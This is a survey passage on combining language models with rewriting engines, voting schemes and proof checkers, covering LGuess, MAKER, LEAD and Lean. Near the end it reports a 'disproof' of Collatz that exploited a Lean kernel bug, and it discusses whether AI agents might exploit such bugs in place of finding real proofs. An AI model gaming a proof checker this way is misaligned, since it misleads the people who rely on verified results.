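The engine applies all the rules in rounds. It stops when no rule adds anything new, meaning the e-graph is saturated, or when it runs out of time or memory. It then extracts the expression in the original expression's e-class that minimizes a user-supplied cost function. If that function counts symbols, the result here is *a*.

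Because e-nodes point to e-classes rather than to single expressions, a small e-graph can hold many expressions. *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (Suciu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a term with seven f's, each of which may become a g. An e-graph with seven e-nodes in four e-classes represents all 2⁷ = 128 versions.

### Why e-graphs grow too large

This compactness is not enough for the commutative and associative laws. Rosin, Ullrich and Hack (2026), in *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation*, calculate the size of the saturated e-graph for a sum of n different variables. Each non-empty subset of the variables has its own e-class, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 of them. A subset of k variables, with k at least 2, can be split into a left and a right part in 2ᵏ − 2 ways, and each split needs an e-node. Together with the n single variables, this gives 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n +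 1 e-nodes. The total for ten variables is 57,012, which is small compared with the 17.6 billion ways of writing the sum, but for 20 variables it is about 3.5 billion.

Some e-graphs never stop growing. If an e-graph starts with a·0, the rule x·0 → 0 puts a·0 and 0 in the same e-class. The e-graph then represents a·(a·0), which the associative law regroups as (a·a)·0. This adds a·a, and later rounds add longer products.

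Rosin and colleagues address this by storing a sum as an unordered collection of its parts, which reduces the e-graph for n variables to a size proportional to n. But the size remains exponential with some other rules, and the method can miss matches. For example, it does not treat a+b as a single part that cancels in a+b+(−(a+b)).

Kœhler and colleagues instead had programmers guide the search by writing sketches, which are partly specified programs that serve as checkpoints between the original program and the optimised one. Without sketches, equality saturation found only two of seven optimisations of matrix multiplication, even with an hour and 60 GB of memory. With at most three sketches for each optimisation, it found all seven in seconds, using less than 1 GB. In LGuess, a language model guides the search in place of the programmer.

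### How comparisons become checkpoints

LGuess works in phases. In each phase, Willsey and colleagues' engine, egg, builds a new e-graph from the current expression and expands it up to a set limit. LGuess then selects one expression from the e-graph as a checkpoint and starts the next phase from it. It stops when a phase leaves the checkpoint unchanged.

The e-graph is far too large to fit in a prompt, so the language model, GPT-4o, receives only two expressions at a time and picks the one that makes more progress. Comparing all the expressions this way would take too many queries. LGuess therefore uses these choices to train a small probability model that selects which expressions to compare next.

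The probability model gives each symbol a probability that depends on the operator above it and on its position among that operator's arguments. An expression's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities. For x+y, this is the probability of + at the top, times that of x as the first argument of +, times that of y as the second. Because the model is so simple, LGuess can quickly draw random expressions from a huge e-graph.

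In Peng and colleagues' example, which starts from (x+y)², each of the five symbols (the square, ·, +, x and y) has a probability of 0.2 in every place. Suppose LGuess draws (y+x)² and (x+y)·(x+y), and GPT-4o chooses the second. LGuess multiplies a probability by a constant α each time it contributes to the chosen expression and divides it by α each time it contributes to the other. With α = 2, the value for x as the first argument of + rises from 0.2 to 0.8, because x+y occurs twice in the chosen expression, and the value for y in that place falls to 0.1. Rescaling the values to add up to 1 changes these to 0.53 and 0.07. The second argument changes in the same way with x and y reversed, so x+y is now 64 times as likely as y+x. This one choice has steered LGuess away from seven of the ten expressions in the first e-graph, all of which contain y+x.

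This works only if promising expressions share visible features. Peng and colleagues base that assumption on the success of human-written sketches, which also describe only the form of a program.

### From (x+y)² to x²+y²

The task in the example is to simplify (x+y)² in an algebra where a+a = 0 for every a, as in arithmetic modulo 2. The answer is x²+y², because the two copies of x·y cancel. GPT-4o could give this answer but could not write a valid chain of rewrites leading to it. The engine needs seven rounds to find it alone, so Peng and colleagues assume a limit of two rounds per phase to show how checkpoints help. LGuess selects four:

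1. **(x+y)·(x+y)**, after the engine writes out the square.
2. **(x·x + y·x) + (x·y + y·y)**, after it multiplies out the brackets.
3. **(x·x + 0) + y·y**, after it turns y·x into x·y, brings the two copies together and replaces their sum with 0.
4. **x² + y²**, after it removes the 0 and writes the products as squares.

A fifth phase changes nothing, so LGuess stops. In the first phase, GPT-4o preferred (x+y)·(x+y) to x·(x+y) + y·(x+y), even though the second expression was one step closer to the answer. This did no harm, because a checkpoint only has to make some progress.

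### Factorising 320 polynomials

Peng and colleagues tested LGuess on turning expanded polynomials back into products. A program multiplied two to five sums of variables, expanded the result and shuffled it. For example, y·(x+y+z) became z·y + (x·y + y·y). They used 20 tasks for each combination of two to five factors and two to five variables, with a limit of 150 seconds per task. LGuess used ten rounds of comparison per phase.

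LGuess solved 255 of the 320 tasks, and egg alone solved 204. GPT-4o solved only 3 when it had to write the whole chain of rewrites, and it often skipped steps or used rules that were not on the list. On the 80 hardest tasks, which had at least four factors and four variables, LGuess solved 30 and egg alone solved 2. The relative difference was much smaller on the other 240 tasks, where LGuess solved 225 and egg alone solved 202.

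Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement over egg to working in phases, which keeps each e-graph small. It is unclear how much the language model contributed, because they did not test a solver that worked in phases but chose its checkpoints by a fixed rule, such as the fewest symbols. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is also harsh, since a correct factorisation did not count without a valid chain, even though multiplying out the factors would verify it.

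GPT-4o is also an old model, which OpenAI (2026) removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Newer models may choose better checkpoints, or write much longer chains without an engine. The test covered only one kind of task, for which computer algebra software has specialised algorithms. Peng and colleagues planned to try LGuess on practical programs and to investigate why it failed on the other 65 tasks.

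### Sound but not complete

A reasoning system is sound if everything it derives is true. LGuess is sound as long as its rules are sound and the engine applies them correctly. Every checkpoint comes from the same e-class as the expression before it, so the result equals the input no matter what GPT-4o answers. LGuess also keeps the chain of rewrites, which another program can check step by step.

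The rules also have to suit the problem. For ordinary numbers, a+a → 0 is false, and the derivation above would "prove" that (1+1)² = 1²+1², or 4 = 2. False rules can do more damage in an e-graph than in ordinary rewriting, because each false equation merges two e-classes. Suppose an e-graph contains the undefined expression 0/0. The rule x/x → 1 makes it equal to 1, and 0/x → 0 makes it equal to 0, so 0 and 1 end up in the same e-class. Then x = x·1 = x·0 = 0 for every x.

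LGuess is incomplete. The engine may reach its limit before it finds a useful expression, the comparisons may miss that expression, or GPT-4o may choose a dead end. Each new phase also discards the previous phase's alternatives, which a one-way rule such as a+a → 0 can make impossible to recover.

Equality saturation without a language model is complete only if it saturates. Suciu and colleagues prove that a saturated e-graph shows whether two expressions are equal under the rules, if both sides of every rule contain the same variables and the engine applies the rules in both directions. They also prove that no program can decide in every case whether saturation will occur. According to Pal and colleagues, saturation is rare in practice.

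### EggMind and reusable strategies

EggMind uses a language model in advance to write a strategy that the engine can reuse on a family of problems, whereas LGuess has to query one for every new problem. *LLM-Guided Strategy Synthesis for Scalable Equality Saturation* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines a strategy as a plan that groups the rules into phases, sets how often each phase repeats and specifies when to prune the e-graph. The language model proposes strategies, and EggMind tries them on sample problems. From successful runs, EggMind extracts short sequences of rule types that led to better programs, and the model can use these sequences in its next proposals.

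The main test was on vector code, which processes several numbers with one instruction. Compared with running all the rules at once, EggMind's strategy reduced the cost of the final programs by 45.1% and peak memory by 69.1% on average. For multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices, memory use fell from 21.6 GB to 0.74 GB. The programs also had a 20.6% lower cost than those from an expert's hand-written strategy, and the engine found them 2.21 times as fast. Writing the strategy took 32 minutes and about $3.16 in model fees.

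These costs are estimates from a formula, not measured running times. EggMind's strategy can beat the full set of rules only because each run had a limit of 600 seconds and 25 GB. If the e-graph saturated under all the rules, it would contain everything the strategy could find. For the same reason, strategies help only with hard searches. On standard programs for tensors (multidimensional arrays), unguided saturation often found its best result within one or two rounds, so Yin and colleagues made the search harder by adding rules. EggMind then found programs with lower estimated costs in 13 of 17 cases, tied in the other four and ran nearly 12 times as fast.

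General coding agents were less successful at writing strategies. Four of them, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, did no better on average than unguided saturation when they wrote code for the engine directly. When they used the strategy language that Yin and colleagues designed, the best agent reduced costs by 18.6%, compared with 47.8% for EggMind in the same test. Much of EggMind's success therefore comes from the language and procedure that people designed around the model.

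EggMind's results are sound for the same reason as LGuess's. A strategy affects only which rules the engine applies, when it applies them, and which equal expressions it keeps. But pruning can remove an expression that a later phase needs, so EggMind is not complete either.

### A prover that can ignore its advice

A hybrid system can also be complete if it falls back on a full search when the neural part fails. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025) built such a system for syllogisms, which are arguments made of statements such as "All a are b" and "Some a are not b". Each problem has about 40 premises and a conclusion to prove.

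One fine-tuned language model selects the premises the proof needs, and another suggests a statement to use in a proof by contradiction. For example, suppose that all a are b, all c are d and some a are not d. To prove that some b are not c, the prover assumes the opposite, that all b are c. It follows that all a are d, which contradicts the third premise. If the second model suggests "All a are d", the prover can try that statement first instead of working through every possible one.

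The prover begins with only the selected premises and, if it finds no proof, starts again with all the premises. The suggestions for contradictions affect only the order of the search. The search therefore always ends, and the system is sound and complete however bad the advice is.

This guarantee also requires the software to discard any premises that were not in the problem, since a proof that used them would be worthless. When the first model left out a necessary premise, it usually also included some invented ones. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues describe the selection as a subset of the given premises, but their pseudocode does not check that it is.

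On about 2,000 provable conclusions, the prover alone took roughly 500,000 steps in a typical case, while the hybrid took about 250. The language models were right 93% to 95% of the time. Versions trained without the shortest arguments were right on only 67% to 85% of them, but with their help the prover still needed only about 500 to 1,300 steps. Because the prover checks the models' advice, a drop in their accuracy slows the search but doesn't make the results incorrect.

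The step counts probably exaggerate the practical benefit. They exclude the language models' running time, and the prover is basic and guesses the links in chains such as "all a are b, all b are c". An ordinary graph search would find these chains quickly. The models also cannot save work when a conclusion does not follow from the premises, because the prover has to complete the search before rejecting it.

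Adding the same fallback would not be enough to make LGuess complete, because equality saturation may never end, whereas a full search for a syllogism always does.

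## Splitting a task into single steps and voting on each

LGuess avoids false answers by leaving every rewriting step to an engine. When a language model has to carry out the steps itself, a program can ask it for each step several times and accept the reply that wins a vote. In November 2025, researchers used this method to get a small language model through 1,048,575 moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Five months earlier, the same puzzle had set off a dispute over whether language models can reason.

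### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never place a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. The other models' accuracy also collapsed at some point, and near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and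 colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. A complete answer takes about ten tokens per move, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen conceded that most models failed with fewer than nine disks, but argued that they were choosing to stop. One model had written that it would cut its list of moves short to avoid making it too long. The same models could write a short program that printed the solution for 15 disks.

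Lawsen also found a scoring error in River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for not solving it.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable cases and the tests with more than 12 disks but kept their conclusion. Their best evidence is where the first error occurred. It typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten, long before the models reached their output limit. These figures are also hard to reconcile with a constant accuracy per move. A model that nearly always completes the 31 moves for five disks should usually get well past move 40 with eight, so accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew.

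Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, took a position between the two sides. They kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. It still failed from about eight disks. When two models took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, mostly because they got stuck in endless loops of legal moves. But Gemini reliably solved River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, even with 100 pairs of people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

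A sudden collapse in accuracy is also limited evidence that a model isn't following an algorithm, because a system that follows one but makes occasional errors can collapse too. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found steep drops in accuracy beyond a certain size. They argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually. But in the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. A system that follows the algorithm and makes an average of one error per 1,000 moves would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

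### One model call per move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, set aside the question of whether models reason and looked for a way to correct their slips. Their system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks by repeating the following loop:

1. A program sends the language model the rules, a solution strategy, the current position of every disk and the previous move.
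2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format.
4. The program repeats the request until one reply has k more votes than any other. Replies count as the same only if they match exactly.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

In the language of rewriting, the position of the disks is the term, each call applies one rule, and the finished stack is the normal form. Fixed code runs the loop, as in the Neural Rewriting System, but GPT-4.1 mini, a general model with no extra training, produces each step. Each call contains only what the model needs for one move, which keeps a long history from degrading its answers.

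The standard strategy for an even number of disks leaves the model little to decide. It moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model therefore needs to know the previous move to tell which kind of turn it is.

Meyerson and colleagues call the third step red-flagging. They had noticed that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write long or badly formatted replies, so they discard such replies instead of trying to repair them. In the full run, the length limit for a reply was 750 tokens.

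### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case. Each reply then raises the right answer's lead by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1−p, until the lead reaches k or −k.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Since the original has k more right votes than wrong ones, the new sequence is ((1−p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so a wrong result is also ((1−p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as a right one. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ). A task with s steps needs s such wins in a row:

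p_full = (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s)

With 20 disks, s is 1,048,575. The table uses p = 0.998, or one error in 500 replies, which is the same order of magnitude as the error rates Meyerson and colleagues measured.

| Required lead k | Chance that a vote goes wrong | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

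Raising k by one makes an error about 500 times less likely, so the task can be about 500 times as long at the same success rate. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In theory, even a much less reliable model, with p = 0.9, would have a 98% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without an error if the required lead were eight.

Each step takes about k/(2p−1) usable replies, so 20 disks with k = 3 take roughly three million replies in total. For a fixed success rate, k grows with the logarithm of s, so the total number of replies grows in proportion to s ln s.

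This cost law depends on each call producing only one move. If each call had to produce m moves, two replies would match only if they agreed on every move, and the cost would grow by a factor of about 1/pᵐ. By the paper's formulas, with p = 0.998 and a target success rate of 95%, batches of 1,000 moves would cost about five times as much as single moves, and batches of 10,000 would cost more than 300 million times as much.

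### The error-free run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates for several models on random samples of single moves. The rates stayed stable as the number of disks grew, unlike in the Apple tests, where models gave the whole solution in one answer. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest expected cost. It needed a three-vote lead at each step for a 95% chance of success.

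MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, although one move took 18 rounds.

A single success is weak evidence for a 95% success rate, since a system that succeeds half the time could easily produce one. The records of individual votes are better evidence, but they also show a weakness in the formula, which treats all moves as equally hard. If they were, the first two replies should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the entire run. There were many more such moves when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies, especially if they also repaired badly formatted ones. A few moves were therefore much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason.

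Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by reducing these double errors. It had little effect on the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were rare.

### What people supplied, and what the vote assumes

People supplied MAKER's strategy, division of the task into steps, notation for positions and tests for suspect replies. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code could solve the puzzle. They chose it because every step has a known answer and the puzzle can be made as long as necessary.

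Voting also works only if the right reply is more likely than any single wrong one at every step. Repeating a request corrects random slips, but not a mistake that is the model's most likely reply. A low temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, can make such a mistake even more likely. Meyerson and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for most votes. A model that chooses a wrong symbol over the right one 55% of the time at temperature 1 will choose it about 88% of the time at 0.1. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the same mistake is less likely to recur.

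*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy" and contrasts it with rules that force a result. The 99% in the table is therefore a prediction from a measured error rate, not a guarantee. In a long task, one unusually hard step missing from the samples could make the real success rate far lower.

Many long tasks also come without a division into steps. In October 2026, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* reported that long tasks were still a central bottleneck for the best models, including GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked second, completed 32 of the 77 tasks. Someone would have to break such tasks into small steps before using MAKER, and the replies might still not match. *DIANOIA* (2026) notes that correct programs can differ in wording, which splits the vote. On one programming test, voting over five samples added only two percentage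 points.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models propose how to divide a task into steps and vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting on single steps fails on Checkers Jumping, another of the puzzles from the Apple tests. In a row of 2n+1 cells, n red checkers start on the left and n blue ones on the right, with one empty cell between them. The two groups must swap places. Checkers can only move forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n+1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12.

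Pushkin and Abbé put the best strategy in the prompt and used one call per move, as in MAKER. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 upward it was wrong more than half the time on a few moves. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at n = 15.

On such a move, voting lowers accuracy. If the right reply has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong reply has the remaining 0.6, the right one wins the vote 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% of the time at k = 10. One such move can spoil the solution even if the other 167 are reliable.

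The models usually chose the right move but wrote the resulting row incorrectly. On its hardest moves, o4-mini left one R out of a long run of Rs, while GPT-5.2 added a B to a run of Bs. Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test it. Ordinary code could also update the row, much as the Combiner does in the Neural Rewriting System, but Pushkin and Abbé wanted to study the models without tools.

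The comparison system used MAKER's vote without its red-flagging. A row with a missing or extra checker has the wrong length, so a format check that counted the cells would have discarded these replies. The experiment is good evidence that voting alone cannot correct a systematic error, but MAKER might solve this puzzle with a suitable check.

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy, LEAD, has the model look several moves ahead whenever its replies disagree:

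1. The program asks for the next move n times. If all the replies agree, it accepts them.
2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves in a single reply, once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. It rejects a reply from the earlier position if its first move differs from the one already made, and asks again.
4. Each remaining reply counts as one vote on the disputed move. Voting continues until one answer leads by three.

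LEAD works because a move that is hard at the start of a reply may be easy in the middle of one. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its reply started with that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two or three moves earlier. When the reply started one move earlier, GPT-5.2 also got the first move right 74% of the time. If the errors on the two moves occurred in the same replies, rejecting replies with a wrong first move would remove nearly all the errors on the hardest move.

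The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

| Checkers of each colour | One reply per move | Vote with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

LEAD solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved every puzzle from n = 13 to n = 16 and 80% at n = 17.

Pushkin and Abbé also tested the method with parts removed. For o4-mini at n = 13, the success rate fell from 76% to 28% without looking ahead and to 0% without combining votes from different starting positions. The benefit of rejecting inconsistent replies is less clear. Without that step, the success rate fell from 76% to 52% at n = 13 but rose from 56% to 64% at n = 12.

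LEAD can still accept a wrong answer if all the initial replies agree on it. If a model gives the same wrong reply 90% of the time, 17 replies will all agree on it in about 17% of cases. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the initial replies to 70 per move. A solution of 323 moves then took 43.5 million tokens, compared with about 0.6 million with one reply per move. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might correct such errors with fewer tokens.

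### A model that keeps its own place

In MAKER and LEAD, ordinary code stores the current position and starts each call. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* tests whether a language model can do this instead. The model must compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit value called a digest. MD5 scrambles four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds, and a single wrong bit in any round makes the digest wrong.

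The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, makes 196 tool calls, with two to set up, three in each round and two to finish. The tools do the arithmetic. The model has to call them in the right order, copy the four numbers from one call to the next and reorder the numbers after each round.

On the provider Fireworks, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct, which corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.8%. Another 71 runs never produced a digest. Some looped or stopped early, and the researchers broke off others during development. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%. On Groq, another provider, only 2 of 73 runs with the same model produced a digest, and both digests were wrong.

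Success depended heavily on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Deleting old reasoning may have helped in Sinha and colleagues' tests, but the earlier answers in those tests still showed the running total. In this task, the model also had to remember which of the four numbers was which.

In a second version, another copy of the language model replaces each arithmetic tool. It answers three times, and the system uses the majority answer. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic slips, such as subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³². But most failed runs went wrong in the main model's own steps, which the vote did not cover. If the main model had miscopied a number, the run still failed even with every arithmetic result corrected.

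Some of the main model's errors were systematic. In seven long runs it jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs contained this jump. Voting might well confirm a mistake that recurs at the same place. A program that counts the rounds, like the one in MAKER, could not make this jump.

More than a third of the digests were wrong, so the results show only that a model can sometimes do tasks like this without a hand-written controller. The paper's conclusion that such tasks do not need one is stronger than these results support.

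### Fixing the control flow in advance

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, instead take nearly all control away from the model. They start from Recursive Language Models, an earlier method for texts too long for a prompt. In that method, software stores the text outside the prompt, and the model writes code to search it, divide it and call itself on the parts. The code may crash, or the model may keep making calls indefinitely.

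Roy and colleagues' system, λ-RLM, replaces the model's code with a small library of fixed operators. SPLIT cuts a text into k parts, MAP applies a function to every part, FILTER keeps the parts that meet a condition, and REDUCE combines the results. The model chooses the type of task from a menu and answers questions about short pieces of text. For some tasks, it also writes the final answer from the partial ones. The core of the system is a recursive function:

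- If the text P has at most τ tokens, solve(P) = model(P).
- Otherwise, solve(P) = REDUCE(⊕, MAP(solve, SPLIT(P, k))), where ⊕ is a rule for combining partial answers, such as joining two lists.

For example, with k = 2 and τ = 16,000, the function splits a text of 128,000 tokens three times to get eight pieces. It calls the model nine times, once for each piece and once for the choice from the menu.

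Roy and colleagues prove that this process always ends and that the amount of computation it needs can be calculated in advance. Their proof resembles the termination argument for arithmetic. Every split produces shorter texts, so the splitting has to stop. They assume that each model call ends and that the operators always return a result.

These guarantees do not cover the accuracy of the answers. If the final answer depends on every piece and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, eight pieces give a success rate of 66% and 64 pieces less than 4%, even if the operators combine them perfectly. Roy and colleagues' own bound has one factor of 0.95 for each piece, so it falls exponentially with the text's length. Their claim that accuracy falls only as a power of the length would require one factor for each level of splitting. Accuracy stays constant only for questions that depend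 on a single piece.

In tests with nine models on four kinds of long-text task, λ-RLM was more accurate than the version with free-form code in 29 of 36 comparisons, and it was three to four times as fast. The average improvement in accuracy reached 21.9 percentage points for the weakest group of models, which probably have the most trouble writing reliable control code.

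## Models that write programs and machine-checked proofs

Instead of carrying out a long procedure itself, a language model can write a program for an interpreter to run, or write a proof for a proof checker to check. An interpreter carries out every step exactly, but it doesn't check whether the program is correct. A proof checker can verify a proof that the program is correct, provided that someone has stated exactly what "correct" means.

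### A short program for a long list of moves

Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a function that prints the solution to the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. In Python, the function needs only five lines:

```
def hanoi(n, a, b, c):
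    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n-1, a, c, b)
        print(a, c)
        hanoi(n-1, b, a, c)
```

To solve the Tower of Hanoi, a model can write a recursive function that moves n disks from peg a to peg c. The function moves the top n−1 disks to b, moves the largest disk to c, and then moves the others on top of it. It works for one disk, and if it works for n−1 disks it also works for n, so by induction it works for any number. The model has to get only these few lines right, so its errors no longer compound with the number of moves. Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with program-aided language models, which write their reasoning as code for an interpreter to run.

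Researchers disagree about what the short program shows about the models' own reasoning. Pushkin and Abbé take it as a sign that the models can plan and understand the algorithm, and that only their execution is unreliable. A person who wrote this function would get credit for understanding the puzzle, even if they lost their place while moving disks by hand.

However, the function is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may remember it. Shojaee and colleagues also found that putting the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference, so the models lacked something other than the procedure. Running out of tokens doesn't explain every failure either. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), similar models attempted the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. Lawsen's test had too few trials to support firm statistical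 conclusions.

The function is evidence that a model can state the rules, but not that it can follow them for thousands of steps. Someone who only needs the moves can run the function in the interpreter.

A program can also run without being correct. If the first inner call is `hanoi(n-1, a, b, c)`, with two pegs in the wrong order, the function still solves the puzzle with one disk, because the inner calls then do nothing. With two disks, it puts the larger disk on the smaller one. Tests would soon reveal this mistake, but they cover only the cases that someone tries. The induction covers every case, although a model can make mistakes in writing the proof too.

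### How Lean checks a rewriting step

Proof assistants are programs that check proofs down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use.

In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the type of the expression and accepts the theorem only if this type matches the statement. For example, the following code proves that (0+x)×2 = x×2 for every natural number x:

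```
example (x : Nat) : (0 + x) * 2 = x * 2 := by
  rw [Nat.zero_add]
```

The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", looks for a part of the formula that matches the left-hand side of a theorem. Here the theorem is `Nat.zero_add`, which states that 0+n = n for every n. The command then builds a proof, which in simplified form is

`congrArg (fun t => t * 2) (Nat.zero_add x)`

The kernel checks this expression from the inside out:

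1. `Nat.zero_add` holds for every n, so applying it to x gives a proof of 0+x = x.
2. `congrArg` turns a proof that two things are equal into a proof that they stay equal inside a larger formula. The larger formula here is t×2, so the result is a proof of (0+x)×2 = x×2.
3. This equation matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

The expression contains all the parts of a rewriting step as Amadio defines it. `Nat.zero_add` is the rule, x is the substitution, and t×2 is the surrounding term, with t marking the hole.

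Another command, `simp`, applies a large collection of such theorems until none of them fits, so it is a term rewriting system that proves each of its steps. Its rules need not be convergent, so it may loop or stop too early if they are badly chosen, but it cannot prove a false equation. For example, `simp` can use the rule x/x → 1 only after proving that x is not zero.

Lean's kernel checks the finished expression, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a command such as `rw` or a language model wrote it. A model that misapplies a theorem gets an error message and can try again. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argues in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel must reject bad proofs on its own, since an attacker could bypass every other component of Lean.

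A proof can still contain a gap, marked by the placeholder `sorry`, or add an axiom that assumes what it is supposed to prove. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, which exposes both problems.

### Errors in the checker

The kernel is also software and can contain bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture states that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n+1 always leads to 1 from any positive whole number. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of certain data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour of his report.

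Nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed the bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical about independent checkers, writing that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that had passed a kernel (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is some evidence that a second checker helps, although the bugs were found through a deliberate search rather than in published proofs.

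A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, as long as set theory is consistent. The proof does not cover the compiler, so a Rust translation called con-ron guards against compiler errors. The official kernel checked the proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in existing software.

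The supervisor, Joachim Breitner, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs instead of finding a real proof, unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at the negative even numbers. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean.

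Without a checker, nobody could rely on a text of that length. If each line had a 99.9999% probability of being right, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about 1 in 24 million. If a step contains an error, the checker's kernel rejects the proof, and the model can correct the error.

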